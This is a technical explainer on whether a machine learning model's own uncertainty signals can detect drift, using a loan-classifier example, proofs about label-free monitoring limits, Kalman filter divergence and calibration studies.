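# Can a learning system's own uncertainty estimates be trusted to monitor its drift?

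## What are the uncertainty signals, and what does it mean for a learning system to drift?

Drift monitoring means checking whether a deployed machine learning model has become less accurate since its developers last tested it. The direct method is to compare predictions with the true outcomes, known as labels. In many applications labels arrive late or not at all, so operators instead watch the model's own uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers or how much several versions of it disagree. This assumes that a model becomes less certain as it becomes more often wrong. The assumption is least reliable when the model keeps learning after deployment, because an update changes the uncertainty estimates along with the predictions.

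Suppose a bank uses a classifier to sort loan applicants into those who will repay on time, repay late or default. The bank updates the model every week, but labels take 12 to 36 months to arrive in consumer credit, and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection, according to Solozobov (2026) in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. This week's update therefore uses loans granted a year or more ago, and nobody can yet tell how well the model handles this week's applicants. Applicants whom the bank turns down never produce a label. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats these missing labels separately from late ones, because which labels are missing depends on the model's own decisions, and this biases any accuracy figure computed from the rest.

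*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) describes a real system with a shorter delay. The system estimates the probability that fraudsters will use a newly added bank account number within 30 days. Most fraudulent accounts are discovered within a few days, but the remaining accounts count as genuine only after the 30 days have passed. September's labels are therefore complete at the end of October, and the model is updated in early November.

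Detectors that need labels raise alarms later when the labels arrive late. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested one on artificial data streams. It found a change after 1,300 samples when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they came 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 samples late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health application that predicts whether a patient will eventually seek treatment. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. With realistic label delays of months to years, the label-based alarm never fired within the simulated period, and the monitors that worked without labels gave no reliable signal either.

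### Drift in the data and drift in the model

Drift is a change over time in the data, the model, or both that can alter the model's error rate. If X is the input and Y is the label, the data's joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X), and either factor can change.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, more self-employed people apply for loans, but a self-employed applicant with a given file defaults as often as before. Such a shift may be harmless, but it raises the error rate when the new inputs fall where the model had few examples and extrapolates badly. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). For example, interest rates rise, and the same file now carries a higher risk. Some papers call these "virtual" and "real" drift. Either can be abrupt or slow. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026)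 distinguishes gradual drift, in which old and new patterns coexist for a while, from incremental drift, in which a single pattern keeps evolving.

Covariate shift and concept drift call for different responses. In Oda's experiments, retraining after a pure covariate shift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. Retraining on a stream whose classification rule had switched raised it from 0.604 to 0.862. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, lists covariate shift as visible in the inputs and concept drift as visible only once outcome labels arrive.

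A frozen model, whose parameters stay fixed after deployment, can drift only because the data change, while an adapted model, whose parameters can be updated on the data it meets, can drift even if the data distribution stays the same. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) isolated this second effect in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*. They trained the same classifier ten times on random resamples of one pool of chemical data and compared the models on the same test molecules. On a bioactivity dataset, two such models differed in accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on average, yet they assigned different labels to 16.1% of the molecules. Across nine datasets, that share ranged from 8.0% to 21.8%. An operator who follows only overall accuracy will miss nearly all of these label changes. At the bank, applicants could qualify one week and fail the next with an unchanged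 file.

Some of those changes correct old mistakes. Others are what *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Predictive entropy, one of the signals below, is of limited use for predicting them. Prastalo and Jablonka retrained the model once more and ranked cases by how much the two versions differed on them. The top 30% of cases included 58% to 100% of the flips, and this ranking identified flips better than ranking by entropy on every dataset.

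The bank may also update the model without waiting for labels, by fitting it to the incoming applications. This is called test-time adaptation, and some versions minimise the model's own uncertainty.

### The signals

A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose it gives an applicant 0.7 for repaying on time, 0.2 for repaying late and 0.1 for default. The **maximum class probability** is 0.7, and one minus that value, 0.3, is a measure of uncertainty.

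**Predictive entropy** uses the whole distribution:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The entropy for this applicant is 1.16 bits. The maximum with three classes is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which the model reaches when it gives each class a probability of one third.

Both numbers come from a single pass through a single model. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned against reading them as the model's confidence. Far from the training data, a network can extrapolate to an extreme raw score, which the softmax then turns into a probability close to one. They instead compare many predictions for the same input, as ensembles do.

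**Ensemble disagreement** requires several models, typically the same network trained from different random starting points. With M members, predictions p₁ to p_M and average prediction p̄, it is

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

If two members both estimate the probability of default at 0.5, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. The entropy of the average therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) proposed this measure of disagreement in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* to choose which examples to label next. They looked for inputs on which a model is uncertain on average while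 each individual setting of its parameters is confident.

**Dropout variance** gets a similar comparison out of one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. Gal and Ghahramani keep it active at prediction time and run the same input through the network T times. For the probability of one class the variance is

(1/T) Σₜ pₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ pₜ)²

Five passes that give 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.02, while five that all give 0.7 have the same mean and zero variance. For numerical predictions, Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to the variance to account for noise in the data. The method only approximates full Bayesian inference, and the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) warns that it can fail, especially far from the training data, which is where a covariate shift may take the model. Its attraction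 is that it adds little computing time. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on seven real data streams. A single plain network took 6,821 seconds in total, dropout with 100 passes took 7,339, and an ensemble of three networks took 15,653.

A **conformal score** measures how badly a pair of input and label fits the model. One common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to that label. The monitor, meaning the procedure that reads a signal and decides whether to raise an alarm, keeps a reference set of n scores from past cases with known labels. The conformal p-value of a new score is

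(1 + number of reference scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

Suppose the reference scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. For the applicant above, "on time" scores 0.3. Four of the nine reference scores are at least that large, so its p-value is (4 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.5. "Late" scores 0.8 and has a p-value of 0.2, and "default" scores 0.9 and has a p-value of 0.1. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level α. At α = 0.1 it contains "on time" and "late", and at α = 0.2 only "on time". If old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The set's size can be computed immediately, but the true label's p-value can't be computed until the label is known. A label-free monitor therefore needs a score that it can compute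 from the input alone, such as the distance to the nearest stored examples.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The formula for ensemble disagreement also splits uncertainty into two kinds. The entropy of the average prediction represents total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members' predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a method for calibrating both kinds, describes aleatoric uncertainty as inherent randomness in the process that generates the data, and epistemic uncertainty as lack of knowledge about that process. For example, two applicants with identical files may behave differently, and more files of the same sort will not change this. But if a model was trained on only three self-employed applicants, more examples would help. The epistemic part looks like the better signal for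 monitoring drift because it should rise when unfamiliar inputs arrive.

In practice, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are harder to separate. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed the probability of an event down to two candidates, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain plausible. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. A monitor that tracks one estimate therefore also tracks the other for most purposes.

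More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, so the common shorthand that it is the part more data can remove is flawed too. In Young's construction, inputs come in two types. All training data are of type A, whose labels are coin flips, while every label of type B equals one hidden bit. The uncertainty about type B is one bit, all of it epistemic. It stays the same however many type A examples arrive, but a single labelled example of type B removes it. Similarly, if a bank has never lent to some group of applicants, further weekly updates on its usual customers may teach its model nothing about that group.

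### Ranking, level and movement

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error measures how far a model departs from this. To calculate it, we sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The calculation needs labels, so the bank can check calibration only on old loans.

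An uncertainty signal can carry information about errors in several ways, and a monitor does not need all of them. *Ranking* means that wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty than right ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 50%. *Level* means that the average uncertainty matches the error rate. *Movement*, the property an alarm depends on, means that the average uncertainty changes when the error rate changes.

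Researchers have known for years that a classifier's confidence can rank inputs well even when its values are misleading. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested maximum class probability as a measure of confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 93%, although the wrong answers had an average probability of 80%. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average probability of 91%, even though the noise contained no digits. Real digits tended to score higher still, so the probability separated them from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

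A signal can also keep ranking predictions correctly by their risk of error when it fails to move with the error rate. Suppose the bank's model scores 1,000 applicants, 800 with a confidence of 0.9 and 200 with a confidence of 0.6, and the signal is one minus the confidence. At first, 80 predictions in each group are wrong. Then the economy changes, and the number of wrong predictions in the less confident group rises to 160, while the applicants look the same as before. Later, an update raises the confidence values from 0.9 to 0.95 and from 0.6 to 0.8 without changing any predicted labels.

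| Situation | Average signal | Error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.16 | 0.16 | 68% |
| After the change, frozen model | 0.16 | 0.24 | 81% |
| After the change, updated model | 0.08 | 0.24 | 81% |

Before the change, the signal's level is exactly right. The concept drift then raises the error rate by half, but the signal stays the same because neither the inputs nor the model has changed. Ranking even improves, because the new errors fall among cases that were already uncertain. After the update, the signal is half its old value, with no fall in error. This is signal suppression, a fall in the uncertainty signal that is caused by an update and has no matching fall in error. The bank can use a signal with a good AUROC to choose which applications to send to a human reviewer this week, but a good AUROC does not guarantee that the signal's weekly average will rise in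 a month with more errors.

### From a signal to an alarm

Any of these signals yields a stream of numbers, one per prediction or one per week, and the monitor has to decide when the stream has changed. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, comes from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It keeps a window of recent values and, as new ones arrive, tries every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it reports a change and discards the older part. While nothing changes the window grows, and small differences become detectable. For values between 0 and 1 the simplest form of the threshold is

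ε = √( (1/2m) ln(4n/δ) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at any one step. With 1,000 values on each side and δ = 0.002, the averages must differ by 0.12.

CUSUM, for cumulative sum, adds up the excess over a baseline. With a baseline μ, a tolerance k and readings xₜ, it computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

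and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. Let μ = 0.12, k = 0.02 and h = 0.2. Weekly readings of 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.22 give sums of 0, 0.01, 0.06, 0.13 and 0.21, and the alarm comes in the fifth week. No single reading was dramatic, but the excess accumulated. The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative that uses the running average as its baseline. *FLAME* (2024), which applies it to models trained across many devices, describes the same two settings: one controls how much deviation the test tolerates, the other tunes the rate of false alarms.

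These settings matter a good deal. Oda tested both kinds of detector on true errors, which are easier to monitor than uncertainty. At default settings, ADWIN had a false-alarm rate of 0.18 and missed 60% of the changes on one family of streams. When Oda tuned Page-Hinkley until it gave no false alarms on unchanging data, it missed every change on that family. Winter and colleagues, who fed predictive entropy to ADWIN, used values of δ from 0.1 on one dataset to 10⁻²⁰ on another. With 1,000 values on each side, lowering δ across that range raises the threshold from 0.11 to 0.23.

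Winter and colleagues had expected better-calibrated methods to detect drift better. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian distribution over the network's weights, clearly had the best calibration on nearly all their streams. They retrained each model whenever ADWIN raised an alarm and scored the resulting predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect. On a stream of insect recordings with abrupt changes, SWAG scored 0.514 and the plain network 0.519, and most of the other differences were also small. The test measures the quality of the alarms only indirectly, through accuracy after retraining, but it gives little reason to choose a signal for its calibration alone.

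The direction of the test also matters when the model updates itself. In the loan example, the update lowers the average signal from 0.16 to 0.08. A CUSUM that adds up only upward excess stays at zero. ADWIN detects changes in both directions and would flag the fall once it had roughly 2,500 applicants on each side of the cut in its window. The operator would then have to work out what caused the alarm, because a real improvement in the model could produce the same fall.

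## Which changes can a model's uncertainty never show?

Some changes, such as the economic change in the loan example, leave every uncertainty signal unchanged. A better signal or a more sensitive detector would not have helped, because if the model is frozen and the mix of applicants stays the same, no monitor that works without labels can detect concept drift more often than it raises false alarms.

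The proof is short. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the inputs that arrive while the monitor runs. The model's parameters are fixed, so its predictive entropy for an input depends on that input alone. The same goes for the disagreement among the frozen members of an ensemble. Dropout adds random numbers, but these have nothing to do with the labels. Whatever the monitor computes is therefore a function T of the inputs, plus perhaps some independent randomness, and the monitor raises an alarm when T falls in some set A. A pure concept drift changes P(Y | X) and leaves the distribution of the inputs alone, so T has the same distribution before and after:

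P(T ∈ A | drift) = P(T ∈ A | no drift)

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false-alarm rate. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet months will also raise an alarm in 5% of the months after the drift. The argument holds only if the whole sequence of inputs keeps its distribution, including its order and correlations. If each applicant looks typical but applicants from the same employer start to arrive together, a monitor can in principle detect the change.

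The proof also covers a model that updates itself on unlabelled inputs, as in test-time adaptation. Each update depends only on the model's earlier parameters, the inputs received so far and possibly some random numbers, so its uncertainty is still a function of the inputs, apart from any such randomness. Adaptation can change how the uncertainty responds to the inputs, but it can't add information about labels that the inputs don't carry.

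*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) extends the result to drifts that slightly change the input distribution. Here δ is the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Computing a score from the inputs cannot increase this distance, so the detection rate is at most the false-alarm rate plus δ. With δ = 0.1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor detects the drift at most 15% of the time. For a sequential monitor such as CUSUM, δ is the distance between the old and new distributions of the whole input sequence.

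Sanderink tested a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs with changed images and with changed labels. Distorting the photographs in 19 ways at five strengths gave 95 batches of 10,000 images. Predictive entropy separated batches with low accuracy from the others with an AUROC of 99.9%, and disagreement between two models did equally well. Sanderink then kept the original 10,000 images and permuted their labels in 95 random ways. The average loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.26, but every label-free method necessarily had an AUROC of exactly 50% because the images were identical each time.

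Simulations closer to the bank's situation gave the same result. Solozobov found that pure concept drift changed none of the label-free measures in two application domains. In another evaluation, Solozobov corrupted labels in one direction while holding the input distribution constant, and the combined monitor detected nothing in any of five periods. Fraudsters can exploit this by changing their methods while keeping the recorded features looking the same.

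Results from real markets are less clear. Sanderink averaged predicted errors over up to 100 US stocks to identify days when a stock-ranking model did badly. Over 1,865 trading days, the average had an AUROC of 55%, which is close to chance. But two indices built from past outcomes scored only 51% on the same task, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of labels. In the last 84 of those days, when the inputs also shifted, the average's AUROC was 75%.

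Early outcomes were more useful. The model ranked stocks by their expected return over 20 days, and Sanderink checked the ranking against returns over the first five days. In periods classified as concept drift alone, a CUSUM on this check had an AUROC of 76%, compared with 39% for a fast monitor that used no outcomes. A bank might use missed first instalments in the same way.

### Assumptions that make the error rate knowable

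An operator who can see that the inputs have shifted may still be unable to work out the model's new error rate. Suppose the operator knows the full old distribution of inputs and labels, and the new distribution of inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this information determines the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if it also determines the new P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input. Without further assumptions it does not, because many versions of P(Y | X) are compatible with the same input distribution.

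Suppose that 30% of applicants are self-employed, and that one third of them default, compared with one seventh of the employed. The overall default rate is 20%. The bank's model has learned these rates exactly and predicts repayment for everyone, because both groups' default rates are below one half. Its error rate is 0.20, and so is its average uncertainty, measured as one minus the maximum class probability. Then the self-employed share rises to 40%.

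If this is a covariate shift, each group defaults as often as before, and the error rate is 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/7 = 0.22. But it could also be a label shift, in which the share of defaulters changes while defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. Half of the old defaulters and a quarter of the old repayers were self-employed. For 40% of all applicants to be self-employed now, 60% of all applicants must be defaulters, so the error rate is 0.60. The inputs and the average uncertainty of 0.22 are the same in both cases.

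Garg and colleagues use a similar example, with Gaussian inputs, to argue that no single method can handle both covariate shift and label shift without knowing which has occurred. Under covariate shift, an operator can reweight old errors by the ratio of the new to the old input density, if the new inputs fall where the old data had examples. Under label shift, the operator estimates the new class shares and uses them to reweight the errors. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends Black Box Shift Estimation for measuring label shift from unlabelled data, but its own test for concept drift uses labels.

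Many label-free detectors monitor the inputs on the looser assumption that P(X) and P(Y | X) often change together, according to *Time to Retrain?* (2024). *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposed a method to track changes in P(Y | X) "vicariously", without labels. The proof above shows that this can work only when P(X) changes too. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) stays within this limit by detecting only drifts in which P(X) changes, alone or together with P(Y | X).

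Garg and colleagues' estimator finds the confidence threshold below which the share of old cases equals the old error rate, then takes the share of new cases below that threshold as the new error rate. On their image and language datasets, it estimated accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier methods. But it assumes that the share of cases below the old threshold still matches the error rate after a shift. Nothing guarantees this, and they state that the method must fail on some shifts.

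Benchmark results can miss such failures. Real data streams rarely come with a record of when drift occurred, so researchers often judge alarms by the model's accuracy after retraining, as Winter and colleagues did. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) point out in *The Window Dilemma* that detectors that raise more alarms tend to score better on this measure, up to a point, probably because the model is retrained more often on recent data. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a detector found concept drift.

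### A variance that ignores the labels

When a model learns from labels, they enter its parameters, and its uncertainty could in principle respond to them. In one of the standard Bayesian models it does not. Take linear regression, y = wᵀx + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with known variance σ², and the weights w have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance Σ₀. Let the rows of the matrix X be the inputs so far and let the vector y hold their labels. Up to a constant, the logarithm of prior times likelihood is

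−½ wᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)w + wᵀXᵀy/σ²

This is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian as well. The quadratic term fixes its covariance:

Σₙ = (Σ₀⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹

The labels appear only in the linear term, so they change the mean but not the uncertainty. Anyone who knew the future inputs could therefore compute the model's uncertainty for the whole year before the first label arrived.

In the simplest case, every input equals 1 and the model estimates a single mean. Let the prior be N(0, 1) and the noise variance 1. After 99 labels that average 0, the estimate is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1. Then the true mean moves to 3, and the new labels average 3. The fourth column of the table gives the estimate's standard deviation when the model knows the noise variance. The fifth gives it when the model must also learn the noise variance, starting from a nearly flat prior. The fifth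 column assumes that the labels before and after the change each have a variance of 1 around their own average.

| Labels since the change | Estimate | Error | Std. dev., noise known | Std. dev., noise learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.73 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 900 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With known noise, the estimate after 100 new labels is 1.5, halfway between the old mean and the new one, and its error is about 21 standard deviations. After k new labels the error is 300/(100 + k) and the standard deviation is 1/√(100 + k), so it takes 22,400 new labels to bring the error down to two standard deviations. The standard deviation would have followed the same path if the mean had stayed at 0. Bayes' rule worked correctly here, but the posterior variance is valid only if the mean never changes, and that assumption was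 false.

The change shows up quickly in the prediction errors. Before the first new label, the model predicts 0 with a standard deviation of √1.01, and the label is about 3. One such error could be chance, so we can divide each error by its predicted standard deviation, square the result, and add up ten of these squares. Without a change, the sum averages 10 and exceeds 29.6 only one time in a thousand. Over the first ten labels after this change, it averages about 90.

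Learning the noise variance makes the uncertainty estimate depend on the labels, because large residuals raise the estimated noise. The standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.13 within ten labels, which a monitor could detect. However, the model fits the jump in the mean as extra noise, and after 100 labels its estimate is still 12 standard deviations from the truth. With several inputs and the usual conjugate prior, the learned noise variance multiplies the whole covariance matrix by a single number, so the bank's model would become less certain about all applicants in the same proportion, even if only the self-employed had changed.

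### Filter divergence

Aerospace engineers ran into the same fault with the Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a changing quantity, such as a spacecraft's position, from noisy measurements. McGee and Schmidt (1985), in *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace*, place its first publicly known application at NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 1960s. The filter stores an estimate x̂ and a variance P, or a covariance matrix if it tracks several quantities. For one quantity that should stay roughly constant, each new measurement yₜ leads to four steps:

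Pₜ⁻ = Pₜ₋₁ + Q

Kₜ = Pₜ⁻ / (Pₜ⁻ + R)

x̂ₜ = x̂ₜ₋₁ + Kₜ (yₜ − x̂ₜ₋₁)

Pₜ = (1 − Kₜ) Pₜ⁻

R is the variance of the measurement noise, and Q is the variance the engineer allows for random movement between measurements. The gain K is the weight given to the new measurement. The prediction error yₜ − x̂ₜ₋₁ is called the innovation. With Q = 0 and R = 1, these steps reproduce the known-noise example above, where the gain had fallen to about 0.01 by the time the mean moved. Only the third step uses the measurements, so the measured values don't affect P or K.

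If the assumed motion is wrong, P still shrinks and K shrinks with it, so new measurements hardly correct the estimate as it moves away from the truth. Engineers called this divergence. Sherman (1965), in *Study to Investigate the Stability in Orbit Determination*, examined the filter's stability for NASA. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, derived a recursion for the actual error covariance, as distinct from the one the filter reports, when the assumed dynamics or noise levels are wrong, and gave conditions that keep it bounded. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, plotted actual variances beside those the filter computes.

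In *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, Hagar (1973) analyzes two spacecraft approaching each other in orbit. A radar measures their closing speed, which the filter assumes is constant. But the speed changes whenever the line between the two craft is tilted from the local horizontal, and the change grows exponentially with time. With the process noise variance Q set to zero, the computed variance after k measurements is P₀R/(kP₀ + R), where P₀ is the initial variance and R is the measurement noise variance. As k increases, the computed variance tends to zero and the estimate settles near a constant, while the error grows without limit.

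The computed covariance can still be an upper bound on the actual error covariance. Hagar cites a theorem that this holds if the values chosen for the initial covariance, Q and R are at least as large as the true ones. The theorem also assumes that the filter's equations of motion are correct apart from random disturbances, which they are not in the rendezvous case.

Some remedies keep the gain from vanishing, and the simplest is a positive Q. With Q = 0.01 and R = 1, the gain settles at 0.095 and the standard deviation at 0.31. If the mean then jumps from 0 to 3 and the new measurements average 3, the error falls to 1.1 after ten measurements and 0.15 after thirty, far faster than before. However, the estimate is less precise while nothing changes. Hagar shows that a constant Q only delays divergence when the model error keeps growing.

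Fading memory gives older measurements less weight. If each step multiplies the old weights by 0.95, the filter relies on the equivalent of 20 measurements, and its standard deviation settles at 0.22. A limited-memory filter drops old measurements entirely. In the 1990s, weather forecasters adopted covariance inflation, which multiplies the computed covariance by a factor slightly above one. All of these methods help the estimate recover faster from a change, but with fixed settings the variance still can't be used to detect one. With Q = 0.01, for example, the standard deviation stays at 0.31 before, during and after the jump.

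Adaptive filters use the innovations instead. If the filter's model is right, the innovations average zero, are uncorrelated over time and have variance Pₜ⁻ + R. When they are larger than this variance implies, the filter can raise Q, which makes its own variance respond to the data. Hagar tested versions that used 1, 10 or 20 residuals and derived a method that re-estimates Q as measurements arrive. In simulations of an orbital rendezvous and of a solar-powered craft travelling around the Sun, these techniques controlled the effect of model errors, and the new method performed particularly well.

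A radar returns its measurement at once, but the bank waits a year or more for the label it needs to compute an innovation. Until then it has only the inputs and its predictions, so it cannot detect a drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If some outcomes are available sooner, the bank can shorten the wait by checking a small labelled sample.

### What remains visible without labels

An operator without labels can still detect covariate shift, label shift that changes the mix of inputs, and concept drift that occurs with either. Changes in the model's predictions are even easier to detect, because the bank can run the old and new versions of the model on the same applications.

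How quickly a shift in the inputs becomes visible depends on how independent they are. Sanderink gives the variance of an average of N scores, each with variance σ² and with an average correlation ρ between pairs, as

σ² (1/N + (1 − 1/N) ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, the average of 10,000 scores is about as precise as the average of 10 independent ones, and adding more scores barely improves it. Stocks that respond to the same news are correlated in this way, and so are loan applicants who depend on the same local employer. Distorted photographs in a large batch are much closer to independent, which helps explain the near-perfect detection in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

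Many visible shifts do no harm. Let r be the new probability density of a case, meaning an input with its label, divided by its old density, and let ℓ be 1 if the frozen model gets that case wrong and 0 otherwise. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, write the loss of accuracy as

accuracy before − accuracy after = E[(r − 1) ℓ]

where the average runs over the old data. Only the cases that the model gets wrong contribute. A shift that makes them more common lowers accuracy, and one of the same size that makes them rarer raises it. On a dataset of adult incomes, for example, a shift towards women can make predictions more accurate, because fewer women in the data have high incomes and "low income" is more often the right answer. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor that is meant to raise an alarm only for shifts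 that reduce accuracy, but it too works from unlabelled data and can catch only those that show in the inputs.

Uncertainty can help tell harmful shifts from harmless ones if P(Y | X) has stayed the same. In the example, the share of self-employed applicants could rise from 30% to 40% or fall to 20%. A test that measures only the size of the change in the inputs gives the same result for both. The model's average uncertainty rises from 0.20 to 0.22 in the first case and falls to 0.18 in the second. The error rate matches it in both cases because the model has learned the correct default rate for each group.

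## Do uncertainty signals track error when the model is fixed between retrainings?

In the last example, the average uncertainty matched the error rate because the bank's model had learned each group's default rate exactly. Real networks only approximate such rates, and their approximations tend to be worst on inputs unlike their training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how much worse the approximations become on such inputs. They trained image classifiers, froze them and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, after replacing some of its categorical inputs at random.

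They compared the plain softmax with dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and several kinds of approximate Bayesian inference. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant T before the softmax. Developers choose T using labelled data from before deployment. For example, with two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the plain softmax gives the leading class a probability of 0.88. Setting T = 2 lowers that to 0.73 without changing the predicted label.

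One of their main measures was expected calibration error, which limits how far the level of the signal can be off. The average confidence minus the accuracy is a weighted sum of the gaps in the bins, and the calibration error adds up the absolute sizes of the same gaps with the same weights. Therefore

|average confidence − accuracy| ≤ expected calibration error

The table gives the median calibration error over all distorted versions of each test set, with the upper quartile in parentheses. If an operator estimates the error rate by averaging one minus the confidence, the estimate is off by at most the calibration error.

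| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.097 (0.135) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.113 (0.149) |
| Dropout | 0.034 (0.174) | 0.043 (0.109) | 0.085 (0.116) |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 (0.110) | 0.032 (0.053) | 0.100 (0.141) |

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortions became stronger. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted images, but ensembles and dropout did better as the shift grew. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage. On the advertising data, which are more like a bank's records than photographs are, the ensemble was no better calibrated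 than the plain network, and temperature scaling made calibration worse.

Uncertainty estimates can be too low and still reveal drift. Suppose distortions raise a model's error rate from 0.09 to 0.40 and its average uncertainty from 0.05 to 0.20. An operator who took the uncertainty as the error rate would underestimate it by half, but a monitor could easily detect the rise. Consistent with this, Sanderink found that predictive entropy picked out nearly all low-accuracy batches of distorted photographs. Ovadia and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested a text classifier on newsgroup posts about topics it had never seen. No answer could be right, yet only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on these posts.

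### Current models under shift

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the recent model ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.038. The recent models were underconfident, whereas earlier studies had mostly found overconfidence. As distortions became stronger, the recent models' accuracy fell, and so did their calibration error. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected by the original procedure, the recent models' calibration error fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older models' error rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

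Calibration error can fall even when uncertainty rises less than the error rate, so a fall doesn't show that uncertainty is a reliable monitor. Shifts tend to lower accuracy more than confidence, which widens the gap between the two in an overconfident model but at first narrows it in an underconfident one. For example, if accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.66 and average confidence from 0.77 to 0.65, the gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.01, even though the error rate has risen by 0.20 and uncertainty by only 0.12.

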